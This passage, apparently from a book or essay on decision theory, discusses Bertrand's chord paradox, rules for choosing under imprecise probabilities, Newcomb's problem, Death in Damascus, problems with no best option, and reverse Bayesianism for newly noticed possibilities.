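*Position.* If a second circle of the same size sits a little to one side of the first, some straws cross both. A narrow bundle of nearly parallel straws might pass about 0.1 from the centre of the first circle and 0.3 from the centre of the second. Under the midpoint method, the probability per unit of distance is 2*t* at distance *t* from the centre, which is 0.2 for the first circle and 0.6 for the second. Two observers, each looking at one circle, would therefore give the same bundle different probabilities. They agree for every bundle and every shift only if the probability per unit of distance is constant, which means *q* = 1 and the answer is 1/2.

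Jaynes notes that the requirement about position alone determines the answer. The requirement about size could have contradicted it, leaving the question with no answer, but the two are compatible.

Jaynes also tested the result with Charles Tyler. They stood and tossed broom straws at a circle five inches across until 128 had landed on it. They then sorted the chords by length into ten groups, and the number in each group fitted the predicted distribution very closely. They therefore tested the whole distribution of lengths, not only the probability of 1/2.

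Ignorance alone can't make straws fall in a particular way, and Jaynes acknowledges that a precise machine could produce any distribution. He explains the fit by arguing that any other distribution would differ between nearby circles, and that a person who can't reliably hit the circle lacks the skill to produce such differences. The prediction should therefore hold whenever the thrower's aiming error is large compared with the circle.

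### Darts, spinners and falling sticks

The argument about position compares the chords that a single straw makes on two circles. Shackel objects that Bertrand's question doesn't link the circles in this way. Bertrand asked about a chord in any circle, and didn't add that choosing it also chooses a chord along the same line in every other circle the line crosses. Tossing straws adds that condition. Jaynes supposed that the straws didn't distort the problem, but on Shackel's account they replace it with a narrower one.

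Drory shows that the same three symmetries can also support the other answers. Suppose an experimenter mounts a straw on a dart, so that the straw can turn, and throws the dart at the circle. Wherever the dart lands, she turns the straw until the dart marks the midpoint of the chord. If we shift the circle a little, the dart stays where it is and still marks a midpoint, but of a different chord, whereas with a tossed straw the line stays where it is and the midpoint changes. For the shift to make no difference, the dart must be equally likely to land in any two equal areas of the circle, so the answer is 1/4.

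To get the answer 1/3, the experimenter stands at the centre of the circle, spins a needle, and walks in the direction it points until she reaches the circumference. There she spins the needle again and draws a line in the new direction, extending it both ways so that it is sure to cross the circle. Nobody has specified which way she faces at either spin, so each angle must be uniformly distributed. The circle can have any size and position, but this adds no condition because she has to find the centre before she starts.

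Drory devised a test in which a falling object selects the chord directly, to answer the possible objection that tossing a straw is the natural way to choose a chord and the other procedures are contrived. He dropped a piece of paper with a circle on it, chose a point on the circumference by twirling a pencil, stood a thin pointed stick upright there and let it fall. In 700 attempts, the stick fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of the resulting chords were longer than the side of the triangle. The expected number is 121 if the probability is 1/3, about 182 if it is 1/2, and about 91 if it is 1/4.

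The two experiments don't conflict. Jaynes predicted what happens when people throw with poor aim, and Drory placed his stick exactly on the circumference. Each result confirms a calculation about one way of producing chords, and Bertrand didn't specify which one to use. Drory concludes that Jaynes's method is useful for finding the distribution once we know the procedure, but can't determine which procedure to assume.

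Jaynes mentions that his method couldn't solve a problem posed by the mathematician Richard von Mises. A mixture of water and wine is at least half wine. What is the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine? If the proportion of wine is uniform between one-half and 1, the answer is 1/2. If the ratio of water to wine is uniform between 0 and 1, the answer is 1/3, because a mixture that is three-quarters wine has one part water to three parts wine. Jaynes suggests that such a problem may be *overdetermined*, with so much left unspecified that no distribution could be indifferent to all of it. If so, treating every gap in the statement as a symmetry would impose contradictory requirements.

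### Any answer from 0 to 1

Some Bayesians have proposed replacing indifference with the *maximum entropy principle*, which selects the distribution with the most entropy, a mathematical measure of uncertainty, among those compatible with what we know. For a finite list of alternatives with no other information, the two principles agree. *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Shackel and Rowbottom, 2020) proves that this proposal doesn't resolve the paradox. The maximum entropy distribution over distances from 0 to 1 is uniform, which gives 1/2, but over midpoints in the circle it is uniform in area, which gives 1/4. Shackel and Rowbottom also note that by suitably matching chords with other measurable things, we can obtain any answer from 0 to 1.

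Swanson (2024), in *The Principles of Probability*, reaches the same range of answers but doesn't regard it as a failure. He constructs a formal logic in which he can state the principle of indifference exactly. Roughly, if exchanging some of the names in a problem leaves the assumptions the same, it must leave the probabilities the same too. Swanson applies this to a disc, an inscribed triangle and a chord whose midpoint has an unspecified probability distribution. The principle requires only that rotating a region of the disc not change the probability that the midpoint lies in it. Swanson proves that, for every number *p* from 0 to 1, the principle is consistent with a probability of *p* that the chord is longer than the triangle's side.

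The idea behind the proof is to choose how likely the midpoint is to fall near the centre. To get a probability of 0.9, for example, we can put the midpoint within 1/2 of the centre with probability 0.9 and in the outer ring with probability 0.1, with all directions equally likely. This satisfies the rotation requirement, and the same method works for any other probability.

Swanson says that the three answers look paradoxical only if we expect the principle of indifference to give a unique one. His version narrows down the possible distributions but often leaves many. This weaker version avoids the contradiction, but it doesn't help people who wanted the principle to supply a missing probability. Shackel argued against the stronger claim that the principle is sufficient to supply one.

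Even Swanson's weaker principle gives results that depend on how we describe a problem. If all we know is that a number *c* lies between 0 and 1, the principle places no restriction on the distribution of *c*. But if we also give the name *d* to 1 − *c*, the distribution must be symmetric, so that *c* is as likely to be below one-half as above it. If we instead define *d* by a formula that swaps the numbers below one-third with those above it, *c* must be as likely to be below one-third as above it. Swanson's explanation is that the definition changes the problem, since we now have two numbers and no way to tell which was the original. That may be right, but then anyone stating a problem has to be careful even about definitions that look harmless.

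### Betting on the chord

A person may have to act without knowing which answer is right. Suppose a ticket costs 0.40 and pays 1 if the chord is longer than the side of the triangle. Someone can buy the ticket, sell it (take the 0.40 and pay out 1 if the chord is longer) or do neither. To keep things simple, let utility equal money. If the probability of a longer chord is *p*, the expected gain is *p* − 0.40 from buying and 0.40 − *p* from selling:

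| | *p* = 1/2 | *p* = 1/3 | *p* = 1/4 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | +0.10 | −0.067 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Sell | −0.10 | +0.067 | +0.15 | −0.10 |
| Do neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a single probability, the table gives a definite recommendation. Someone who accepts Jaynes's answer should buy, and someone who accepts either of the others should sell. Picking one of these probabilities is a form of regularisation.

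The bettor can instead keep all three probabilities and choose the act whose lowest expected utility is highest. This is the cautious rule that favoured walking over the bus, and it is called *maximin expected utility*. By this rule, the bettor should neither buy nor sell here, since buying could have an expected loss of 0.15 and selling an expected loss of 0.10. With these three probabilities, a bettor who follows the rule will buy below 0.25, sell above 0.50 and refuse to trade at any price in between.

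The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule of *E-admissibility* permits an act if it has the highest expected utility for at least one probability in the set. If the bettor can only buy or decline, both are permissible, because buying is better at 1/2 and declining is better at 1/3 and 1/4. Both are also permissible if she can only sell or decline.

When all three acts are available, the two rules conflict. Buying is best at 1/2 and selling is best at 1/3 and 1/4, so doing neither is never best. E-admissibility therefore rules out the act that maximin expected utility recommends. But if the set also contains 0.40, all three acts have an expected gain of zero at that probability, so all three are E-admissible. Including 0.40 would be reasonable, because someone who used the radius method with probability 0.6 and the midpoint method with probability 0.4 would draw a longer chord with probability 0.40.

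Under the weighted rule from the bus example, with equal weights on the highest and lowest expected gains, buying scores −0.025 and selling scores +0.025, so the bettor should sell. For the same table, one of the earlier rules recommends doing neither, and another permits only buying or selling. Using a further rule to choose among the three raises the question of how to choose that rule.

It also matters whether the bettor considers her choices separately or together. Suppose the chord ticket costs 0.30, and a second ticket, which pays 1 if the chord is *not* longer, costs 0.55. Each ticket alone has a lowest expected gain of −0.05, so a bettor who follows maximin expected utility and decides on each separately will decline both. But the two tickets together cost 0.85 and are certain to pay 1, so if she treats the offers as one decision, she should buy both and gain 0.15.

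### Widening the set

Bertrand gave three answers, but the arguments of Swanson and of Shackel and Rowbottom provide no reason to consider only those three. So let the set contain every probability from 0 to 1, and let the price of the ticket be *c*, strictly between 0 and 1. The lowest expected gain from buying is −*c*, when the probability that the chord is longer is 0. The lowest expected gain from selling is *c* − 1, when that probability is 1. Both are negative, so maximin expected utility recommends neither buying nor selling at any such price, not even buying at 0.01 or selling at 0.99.

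E-admissibility goes to the opposite extreme. It permits buying at 0.99, because that is best if the probability is 1, and selling at 0.01, because that is best if the probability is 0. The weighted rule still makes a recommendation, but at 0.40 the recommendation has switched from selling to buying, even though the bettor has only admitted more possibilities and learned nothing new about the chord. Buying now scores +0.10 and selling scores −0.10, because averaging the two extremes amounts to setting the probability at one-half.

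Formal rules can therefore give advice when there is no unique probability, and sometimes they agree. With Bertrand's three answers, all of these rules recommend buying a ticket that costs 0.20. But somebody has to decide which probabilities are in the set, and the advice can change with a single assumption. If the bettor accepts only Jaynes's requirements about orientation and size, every probability strictly between 0 and 1 is still possible, and maximin expected utility still recommends refusing every price. If she also accepts his requirement about position, a single probability is left, and she should buy at any price below 0.50.

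She might do better to ask how the chord will be drawn. If someone tosses long straws with poor aim, the probability is about 1/2 and all the rules recommend buying at 0.40. If Drory drops his stick, it is about 1/3 and they all recommend selling.

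## When the choice situation itself is in doubt: Newcomb's problem and choices with no best option

The player in Newcomb's problem seems to have every number she needs, unlike the bettor in Bertrand's problem, who lacked a probability because nobody had told her how the chord would be chosen. People still disagree about what the player should do. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem around 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

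The player faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. She can take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast her choice. The predictor put the million in the opaque box if she was forecast to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. The player knows all this but not the forecast, and she wants as much money as possible.

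| | Forecast: opaque box only | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Gardner describes an enormous outpouring of letters after he put the puzzle to readers of *Scientific American* in 1973. Professional philosophers haven't settled it. In a 2020 survey cited in the Wikipedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% of them favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one.

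### Two calculations

Let utility equal money, and suppose the forecast is right with probability 0.99 whichever act the player chooses. If she takes only the opaque box, the million is there with probability 0.99. If she takes both, it is there with probability 0.01. The expected utilities are then

One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

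*Evidential decision theory* uses these conditional probabilities, which treat an act as evidence about the state of the world. It recommends taking one box.

*Causal decision theory* evaluates an act only by what it would bring about. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and nothing the player does can change that. If *p* is her probability that the million is there, taking only the opaque box has an expected utility of 1,000,000*p*, and taking both boxes has an expected utility of 1,000,000*p* + 1,000. Taking both is therefore better by 1,000 whatever *p* is.

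The predictor doesn't have to be very good for the two theories to disagree. If the forecast is right with probability *r*, the evidential figure for one box is 1,000,000*r*. For both boxes it is

1,001,000 × (1 − *r*) + 1,000*r* = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*r*

The two expected payoffs are equal when 2,000,000*r* = 1,001,000, so the break-even accuracy is 0.5005, slightly better than a coin toss.

But "right 90% of the time" can mean two things, as Schmidtz and Wright note in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, crediting the point to Isaac Levi. It may mean that 90% of the people who take one box were forecast to do so, or that 90% of the people forecast to take one box do so. Suppose that among 100,000 players the predictor forecasts one box for 10 and both boxes for 99,990, and is right about 90% of each group. Nine of the 10 take one box and get $1 million. But 9,999 of the others also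 take one box and get nothing. People who take one box get about $899 on average, and people who take both get about $1,011. With these numbers, even evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes. This gap in the specification is easy to close by giving the predictor's accuracy for each act, as in the first calculation above.

### Which states?

The table above has a column for each forecast. Schmidtz and Wright compare it with a table whose columns are the forecast's being right or wrong:

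| | Forecast is right | Forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Taking both boxes dominates in the first table, but neither act dominates in the second. Both tables describe the same game, so something outside them has to determine which one to use.

Savage's framework requires that the choice of act not change the probabilities of the states. In most problems, it doesn't matter whether we read this as a condition on causes or on conditional probabilities, but in Newcomb's problem it does. The player's choice has no causal effect on the forecast, so the first table meets the causal condition. It fails the probabilistic one, because each forecast is much more probable given one act than given the other. The second table meets the probabilistic condition, since the forecast is right with probability 0.99 whatever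 she does. It fails the causal one because the forecast is already fixed, so her choice determines whether it is right.

Nozick favoured the causal condition, and stipulated that the choice does not influence the boxes. Schmidtz and Wright retell a case he used to support the condition. Joe's father is either Stu, who died of an inherited disease, or Tom, who did not. Stu's disease is genetically linked to a taste for academic life. Joe would rather be an academic, but becoming an athlete would be evidence that Tom is his father and that he will stay healthy. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career for that reason, since Joe can't change who his father is.

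Similar reasoning arises in the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. With Newcomb's payoffs, a player who cooperates gets $1 million if her partner cooperates and nothing otherwise. Defecting gets her $1,000 more in either case. If the partner thinks much as she does, her cooperation is good evidence that the partner will cooperate too. Schmidtz and Wright argue that this gives her a reason to cooperate only if her choice causes the partner's.

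### Does the description ever end?

Maitzen and Wilson (2003) argue in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress* that nobody can solve Newcomb's problem because nobody can understand it. If the player sees the two boxes but does not believe that their contents depend on a forecast, she should obviously take both, and this is not yet Newcomb's problem. So the description has to add that she believes a predictor has forecast how many boxes she will take.

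Maitzen and Wilson then ask in what circumstances she is supposed to be taking the boxes. If she doesn't believe in those circumstances that a predictor has forecast how many boxes she will take, the answer is trivially "two". So she must believe it. But the phrase "how many boxes she will take" raises the same question again, and so does every expansion of it. They conclude that a full description would be infinitely long, whatever the predictor's accuracy and however much money is in the boxes.

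The argument assumes that we must pick out the circumstances by listing what the player believes in them. We could pick them out by time and place instead. "How many boxes you will take in this room at noon tomorrow" is a finite phrase, and someone can understand it without knowing the number. Similarly, people can understand a survey question about what share of respondents will answer "yes" to that same question, even though their answers may depend on how they expect others to answer.

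Maitzen and Wilson consider the objection that the problem requires only the conditional probabilities, not a forecast. They reply that the probability that a player finds the million given that she takes one box is undefined if her probability of taking one box is zero. A rational player, they say, will set that probability to zero unless she already accepts the conditional probabilities, and she can't accept them unless it is above zero. But this shows only that accepting the conditional probabilities and giving one-boxing a positive probability depend on each other. A player who hasn't made up her mind can do both at the same time.

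The regress is more troubling when two agents are each trying to predict the other. Maitzen and Wilson find one in the prisoner's dilemma played only once. *Timeless Decision Theory*, an online essay, describes a similar regress, in which agent A cooperates only if it predicts that agent B will cooperate if B predicts that A will, and B follows the same rule. The essay contrasts this with Newcomb's problem, where the other party's behavior is given in the problem statement.

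### One problem or two games?

A different complaint is that the description mixes two games, each of which has a clear answer. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, call the person who takes one box Fearful and the person who takes both Realist. Let *y* be the player's choice and *g* the predictor's guess. Fearful and Realist agree about the payoffs, but they write the joint probability of choice and guess differently:

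Fearful: P(*y*, *g*) = P(*g* | *y*) × P(*y*)
Realist: P(*y*, *g*) = P(*g*) × P(*y*)

In Fearful's game, the predictor sets P(*g* | *y*), the probability of each guess given each choice, and the player sets only P(*y*). If the guesses are accurate enough, she should take one box. In Realist's game, the predictor sets P(*g*) and the player independently sets P(*y*), so she should take both boxes. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the principles of dominance and expected utility maximisation don't conflict, because expected utility gives a single answer once we specify the game.

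The two games can't be merged. Suppose the player gives each choice some positive probability, independently of the predictor's guess. Then the predictor's accuracy when she takes one box is the probability that the predictor guesses "one", and its accuracy when she takes both is the probability that it guesses "both". These probabilities add up to 1, so the predictor cannot be more than 50% accurate for both choices. A predictor who was 99% accurate for each would need them to add up to 1.98.

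A longer version of the paper, also called *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?*, checks three ways of combining the games. One reproduces Realist's game, and the other two let the player and the predictor make choices that no joint probability distribution fits. On this account, the statement of Newcomb's problem is underdetermined if we treat the two games as alternatives and incoherent if we require both at once.

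But Fearful's game doesn't fit Newcomb's story very well. Wolpert and Benford acknowledge in a note that in conventional game theory the player would move first and the predictor would respond, which contradicts the stipulation that the predictor moves first. Realist's independence contradicts the stipulation that the predictor is accurate. If these were the only completions, no version would satisfy everything Nozick stipulated.

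But we can add a third variable, such as a disposition that affects both the guess and the choice. Suppose that of 1,000 players, 500 are disposed to take one box and 500 to take both. The predictor detects every disposition, and 99% of players act on theirs:

| | Take the opaque box only | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Disposed to take one (million in the box) | 495 players get $1,000,000 | 5 players get $1,001,000 |
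| Disposed to take both (box empty) | 5 players get $0 | 495 players get $1,000 |

People who take one box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000, as in the evidential calculation. Yet nobody's choice affects what is in the box, and everyone who took one box left $1,000 behind. So the problem has a completion in which the predictor moves first, is 99% accurate for each choice and isn't influenced by the player's choice. Wolpert and Benford could reply that these players aren't free to choose in Realist's sense, but the record of the first 1,000 players doesn't prevent the next one from taking whichever boxes she likes.

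### A test

We can test whether a dispute is about missing information by supplying all of it and seeing whether the dispute continues. The table of dispositions fixes the causal structure and every frequency, but it leaves open what the player knows about herself. If she knows she is disposed to take one box, she knows the million is there. If she knows she is disposed to take both, she knows the opaque box is empty. In either case, evidential decision theory also recommends taking both boxes. Philosophers call this argument the *tickle defence*, because an agent who can feel the urge behind her act learns nothing further from the act. David Lewis, among others, doubted that people always know their own motives so well.

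Suppose that the player doesn't know her disposition and regards herself as a typical member of the group. She now has all the facts. Both sides accept that people who take one box average $990,000, and that taking the second box adds $1,000 to whatever she gets, but they still disagree about what she should do. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) argue in *The philosopher's paradox* that a decision is an extended process, like a golf swing, which has to cohere with the player's other psychological states. The choice and the forecast then share a common cause, and they conclude that the standard argument for taking both boxes is mistaken. Nozick drew the opposite conclusion about Joe's choice of career, which also has a common cause. In general, according to Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, the two theories are incompatible whenever causal and evidential beliefs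 differ.

The dispute therefore seems to be about the decision rule. In the bus example, expected utility and maximin gave different answers to the same table, and the traveller could at least see that maximin was more cautious. In Newcomb's problem, both sides claim to maximise expected utility, but they disagree about which probabilities to use. If the rule is part of the specification, the problem is still underdetermined even after we have supplied every fact. But if there is only one correct theory of rational choice, the problem is fully specified and one side is wrong.

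Schmidtz and Wright think much of the controversy arises because the problem is underdescribed, since Nozick can stipulate that the choice doesn't affect what is in the boxes, but the player may not be able to believe it. They imagine the opaque box on a distant stage, with someone thumping around underneath and a predictor who also works as a magician. The Wikipedia article describes a mechanism in which the predictor always puts the million in the opaque box and removes it through a trapdoor if the player reaches for the transparent one.

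Even a small doubt of this kind can decide the matter. Let *c* be the player's probability for the trapdoor, and suppose that otherwise the contents are fixed. With the trapdoor, taking one box is better by $999,000. Without it, taking both is better by $1,000. The causal advantage of taking one box is

999,000*c* − 1,000 × (1 − *c*) = 1,000,000*c* − 1,000

which is positive if *c* is above one in a thousand. A player who accepts causal decision theory but is only 99.8% sure of Nozick's stipulation should take one box.

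A perfect record doesn't show that she should take one box, either. Schmidtz and Wright imagine a predictor who has no million dollars, never puts anything in the opaque box, and has this explained to every player. Everyone takes both boxes, so the predictor is never wrong, and taking both is clearly right. They conclude that a tighter description settles which reasoning applies. That is true if the uncertainty was about causes, but the case of the players with dispositions is already tightly described, and people who would take one box there can read the description without changing their minds.

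Few people seem willing to follow either theory in every case. Schmidtz and Wright observe that someone with absolute confidence in dominance would take both boxes even if the transparent one held only a dollar. If the predictor were 99% accurate, someone with absolute confidence in the evidential calculation would leave the transparent box even if it held $979,000. Nozick thought it unreasonable to have absolute confidence in either principle.

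### When every choice can be improved on

Other problems have no best act even though everyone agrees on the facts and the rule. Suppose a player names a positive whole number *n* and receives a utility of 1 − 1/*n*. Naming 10 gives 0.9 and naming 100 gives 0.99. Naming *n* + 1 always gives more than naming *n*, so there is no maximum, and the payoffs approach 1 without reaching it. Randomising doesn't help, because any lottery over the numbers has an expected utility below 1, and some number gives more.

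This problem is fully specified and consistent, but it has no solution, so it fails Hadamard's first condition. If we call a choice irrational whenever a better one was available, then every choice is irrational, and the rule can't help the player choose. It forbids naming a million, which gives 0.999999, and it also forbids refusing to play, which we may suppose gives 0.

A more useful standard is near-optimality. For a small positive number *ε*, an act is within *ε* of optimal if no other act is better by more than *ε*. Naming *n* falls short of 1 by 1/*n*, so with *ε* = 0.01 any number from 100 upwards will do. Such an act exists for every positive *ε*, but the problem doesn't determine *ε*, just as inconsistent measurements don't determine the weight on Tikhonov's penalty. There is no best *ε* either, since a smaller one is always better.

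The philosopher John Pollock described a version of this that unfolds over time. An immortal person owns one bottle of wine that improves every day, so whatever day she plans to open it, the next day would be better. If she reasons this way every morning, she never opens the bottle. Suppose drinking on day *n* is worth 1 − 1/*n* and never drinking is worth 0. Each extra day of waiting brings the value closer to 1, but waiting forever gives her 0, the lowest possible value.

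She could decide in advance to drink the wine on day 100 and keep to that plan. A critic will point out that on day 100, waiting until day 101 is still better, so she would knowingly be choosing the worse of two options. She can reply that she has to do this on some day if she is ever to drink the wine, and that by day 100 waiting another day gains her only about 0.0001.

This works because the wine's value has a ceiling. If the wine is worth *n* on day *n*, she can always gain more than any given *ε* by waiting longer, so no day is near-optimal. She could then decide what would be good enough, which is called satisficing. Or she might discover that her description of the problem left something out. If the bottle has a 1% chance of breaking each day, opening it on day *n* has an expected value of *n* × 0.99ⁿ, which is highest on days 99 and 100. This small risk gives the problem an optimum,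 but it also makes it a different problem from Pollock's, in which the bottle is sure to last.

### A prize for irrationality

Sometimes nobody can say what the payoffs are. The philosopher Haim Gaifman imagined a player, Adam, who gets $100 if he doesn't lose a game of checkers. His opponent promises him another $1,000 if he behaves irrationally during the game. Should Adam lose on purpose?

Suppose that losing on purpose would be irrational and playing to win would be rational. Then losing pays $1,000 and playing to win pays $100, so losing is rational. Now suppose instead that losing would be rational. Then it earns no bonus and pays nothing, while playing to win pays at least $100, so losing is irrational. The payoffs depend on which act is rational, which in turn depends on the payoffs. Since either assumption leads to a contradiction, no assignment of payoffs fits the rules.

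This resembles the sentence "This sentence is false". The philosopher Robert Koons later based a wider study of paradoxes about belief and rationality on the puzzle. In the terminology of completions, Adam's problem is incoherent. More information about checkers or his opponent won't help, because the conditions he already has contradict each other. Somebody has to change one of them. For example, the opponent could promise the bonus for any move that an independent expert, who hasn't heard about the bonus, judges to be a blunder. Adam should then blunder and collect $1,000.

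In Newcomb's problem, unlike this puzzle, the predictor responds to what the player will do, not to whether doing it is rational. The table of 1,000 players shows that Newcomb's conditions can all be true at once. No similar table exists for Adam as long as "irrationally" has its usual meaning and he knows the payoffs.

### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who helped found causal decision theory, raised a difficulty for it in 1978. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. Death will go to Damascus or Aleppo, following an appointment book based on a very reliable prediction of where the man will be. He can stay or ride to Aleppo, and he will survive only if Death is in the other city.

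Let surviving have a utility of 1 and dying 0, and let *p* be the man's probability that the book lists Damascus. Causal decision theory gives staying an expected utility of 1 − *p* and riding to Aleppo an expected utility of *p*. If he is about to stay, he should think Death has very probably gone to Damascus. With *p* = 0.99, Aleppo has an expected utility of 0.99 and Damascus 0.01. But once he decides on Aleppo, *p* falls to 0.01 and Damascus looks better. Whichever city he chooses, he has a reason to regret the choice before he acts.

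This difficulty does not arise in evidential decision theory. Given either act, his probability of surviving is 0.01, so the two acts are equally good and he may do either. So even with all the facts specified, whether this problem has a stable answer depends on the decision rule.

Richard Jeffrey proposed that an agent should choose a *ratifiable* act, meaning one that still looks best supposing he has decided on it. This identifies what is wrong in the Damascus case but doesn't tell the man where to go, because neither act is ratifiable.

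Other philosophers, including Brian Skyrms, treat deliberation as a process. As the man leans towards one city, he revises *p*, which makes the other city look better. He reaches equilibrium when *p* = 0.5 and both cities score 0.5, and causal decision theory then permits either choice. Critics reply that he still has to choose a city, and as soon as he notices himself packing for Aleppo, *p* changes and the scores are no longer equal. An equilibrium of this kind is also insensitive to some costs. If the ride costs 0.1, staying scores 1 − *p* and riding scores *p* − 0.1. These are equal at *p* = 0.55, so at equilibrium the theory permits him to pay for a ride that, on the evidence, leaves his chance of survival at 1%.

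If the man chooses a city by tossing a coin, and Death can't predict how it will land, he survives half the time. But causal decision theory doesn't recommend paying for the coin, as Arif Ahmed argued in *Dicing with Death* (2014). Suppose the price lowers the expected utility of tossing it from 0.5 to 0.49. Whatever *p* is, one of the two cities has an expected utility of at least 0.5, so choosing that city always ranks above tossing the coin. Yet about half of the people who buy the coin survive, compared with about 1% of those who don't. Ahmed takes this as evidence against causal decision theory. A defender can reply that the man who ends up in the wrong city would have survived in the other one, and that the difference in survival rates is due to Death's skill at prediction, not a mistake in the man's reasoning. This reply is very close to the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's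 problem.

### Different repairs

More information helps in only some of these cases. It helps when a player doesn't know what "90% accurate" means or whether there is a trapdoor, because learning such facts eliminates some of the completions. It can't help Adam, because a problem with no completions will still have none after we add another condition. We have to drop one of the existing conditions instead.

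The player naming a number has a complete and consistent problem with infinitely many acceptable answers but no best one, so she has to change the standard from "best" to "within *ε* of the best". That change would not help Adam, because nobody can say how close an act comes to the best payoff when the payoffs are contradictory. It would not help with Newcomb's problem either, because each side can already name its best act exactly and regards the other side's as a mistake costing either $1,000 or $979,000.

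## When the list of possibilities is incomplete

In Newcomb's problem, Nozick stipulates that the opaque box holds either a million dollars or nothing. Outside philosophers' examples, nobody guarantees that a list of possibilities is complete. People often think of another possibility after they have filled in the decision table, and sometimes after they have acted on it.

### Small worlds and the grand world

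Savage knew that any table a person can write down leaves things out. He called such a simplified description a *small world* and the full one the *grand world*, in which each state determines everything the person cares about.

Savage explained the difference with two proverbs. "Look before you leap" advises people to plan for every eventuality. Someone who took this to the limit would make only one decision in her life, which would be to choose a plan for all of it. He thought that ridiculous as practical advice. "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" advises people to isolate a small problem, solve it, and leave the rest for later.

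Savage's theory fits the grand world exactly, but people have to use it in small ones. As Bradley explains, Savage thought this legitimate if, in the simplified table, the probabilities of the states don't depend on the act and the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the state in which it occurs. Bradley's example is health insurance, with columns for good and poor health and incomes in the cells. An income may be worth more to someone who is ill and has to pay for help, and someone with insurance may take less care of her health. To remove both problems, the person deciding would have to add her genes, the support she can expect from friends, the local health services and much else, until her small world was nearly as detailed as the grand one.

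The economist Ken Binmore concludes in *Rational Decisions* (2009) that Bayesian decision theory applies only in small worlds, where a person can consider in advance every piece of evidence she might receive. People's first judgements about probability usually conflict, but in a small world she can adjust hers until they are consistent. In a large world she may receive evidence she never imagined, and Binmore sees no reason why her beliefs should already be consistent with it.

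### One missing column

Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, describe someone deciding whether to go to the cinema without knowing which film is showing. She considers thrillers and comedies, and then realises that the film might be a drama. Suppose her table at first looks like this:

| | Thriller (0.6) | Comedy (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 3 | 1 | 2.2 |
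| Stay at home | 2 | 2 | 2 |

She should go. Now she gives dramas a probability of 0.2, reduces the other probabilities in proportion, and expects to get nothing out of a drama:

| | Thriller (0.48) | Comedy (0.32) | Drama (0.2) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.76 |
| Stay at home | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

She should now stay home, although she still thinks thrillers are 1.5 times as likely as comedies and likes both as much as before.

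### Keeping the old ratios

The usual Bayesian rule for learning, *conditionalisation*, doesn't cover this change because it can remove states but not add them. To apply it when she learns that something is true, the filmgoer deletes the states in which it is false and scales up the probabilities of the rest, keeping their ratios the same.

Being unaware of dramas also differs from giving them a probability of zero. Someone who gives them zero is certain that the film isn't a drama and should bet heavily on that. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) points out that the question "Have you considered that it might be …?" contains no information, so it shouldn't change the beliefs of someone who is certain. But it can change those of someone who had never thought of the possibility.

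The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for such cases in 2013 and called it *reverse Bayesianism*. If P is the old probability function and P⁺ the new one, then for any two old possibilities *A* and *B* with positive probability that cannot both be true,

P(*A*) / P(*B*) = P⁺(*A*) / P⁺(*B*)

The filmgoer's 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.48 and 0.32, which have the same ratio. The name fits because conditionalisation undoes the change. If she later learns that the film isn't a drama, she deletes that column and gets back 0.48/0.8 = 0.6 and 0.32/0.8 = 0.4.

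In Karni and Vierø's model, a state specifies which consequence each act would have, so two acts and two possible consequences give four states. If the agent discovers a third consequence, this adds five states, making nine, and the change is called *expansion*. If she instead discovers a third act, each old state splits in two according to what the new act would lead to, making eight. This is called *refinement*, and under the rule each old state's probability is divided between its two parts.

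The rule doesn't determine how much probability a new possibility should get. A filmgoer who gave dramas 0.05 and the others 0.57 and 0.38 would also satisfy it, and she should still go to the cinema. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, add an assumption to narrow the range of allowed probabilities.

### When a new possibility is also evidence

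Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism fails whenever a new possibility favours one old possibility over another. In one of their examples, someone sees her partner enter her best friend's house when the partner had claimed to be working late. She concludes that the two are having an affair. Then another friend suggests that they may be planning her surprise party, and an affair now seems less probable relative to an innocent friendship.

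Their example from the history of science is easier to put into numbers. Suppose a nineteenth-century physicist gives probability 0.2 to the hypothesis that all observers measure the same speed of light, and 0.8 to the hypothesis that they don't. She then hears of special relativity, which implies the first hypothesis, and gives the theory probability 0.5. If she keeps her old probabilities for the case where relativity is false, the first hypothesis rises to 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.6 and the second falls to 0.4. The ratio between them has changed from 1:4 to 3:2, but she doesn't seem irrational.

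Refinement can have the same effect. Suppose the filmgoer considers thrillers and comedies equally probable, then realizes that the language of a foreign film may be easy or difficult. She thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so she gives easy language a probability of 0.8. If 70% of films in easy language and 30% of those in difficult language are thrillers, the probability of a thriller rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

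A defender could reply that she should already have taken the owner's tastes into account. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she couldn't, because she hadn't noticed that films differ in this way. Another reply is that she first becomes aware of the new possibility without changing any ratios, and then learns something that changes them. But it is hard to identify what she learns in the second step, since nobody has told her anything new about tonight's film.

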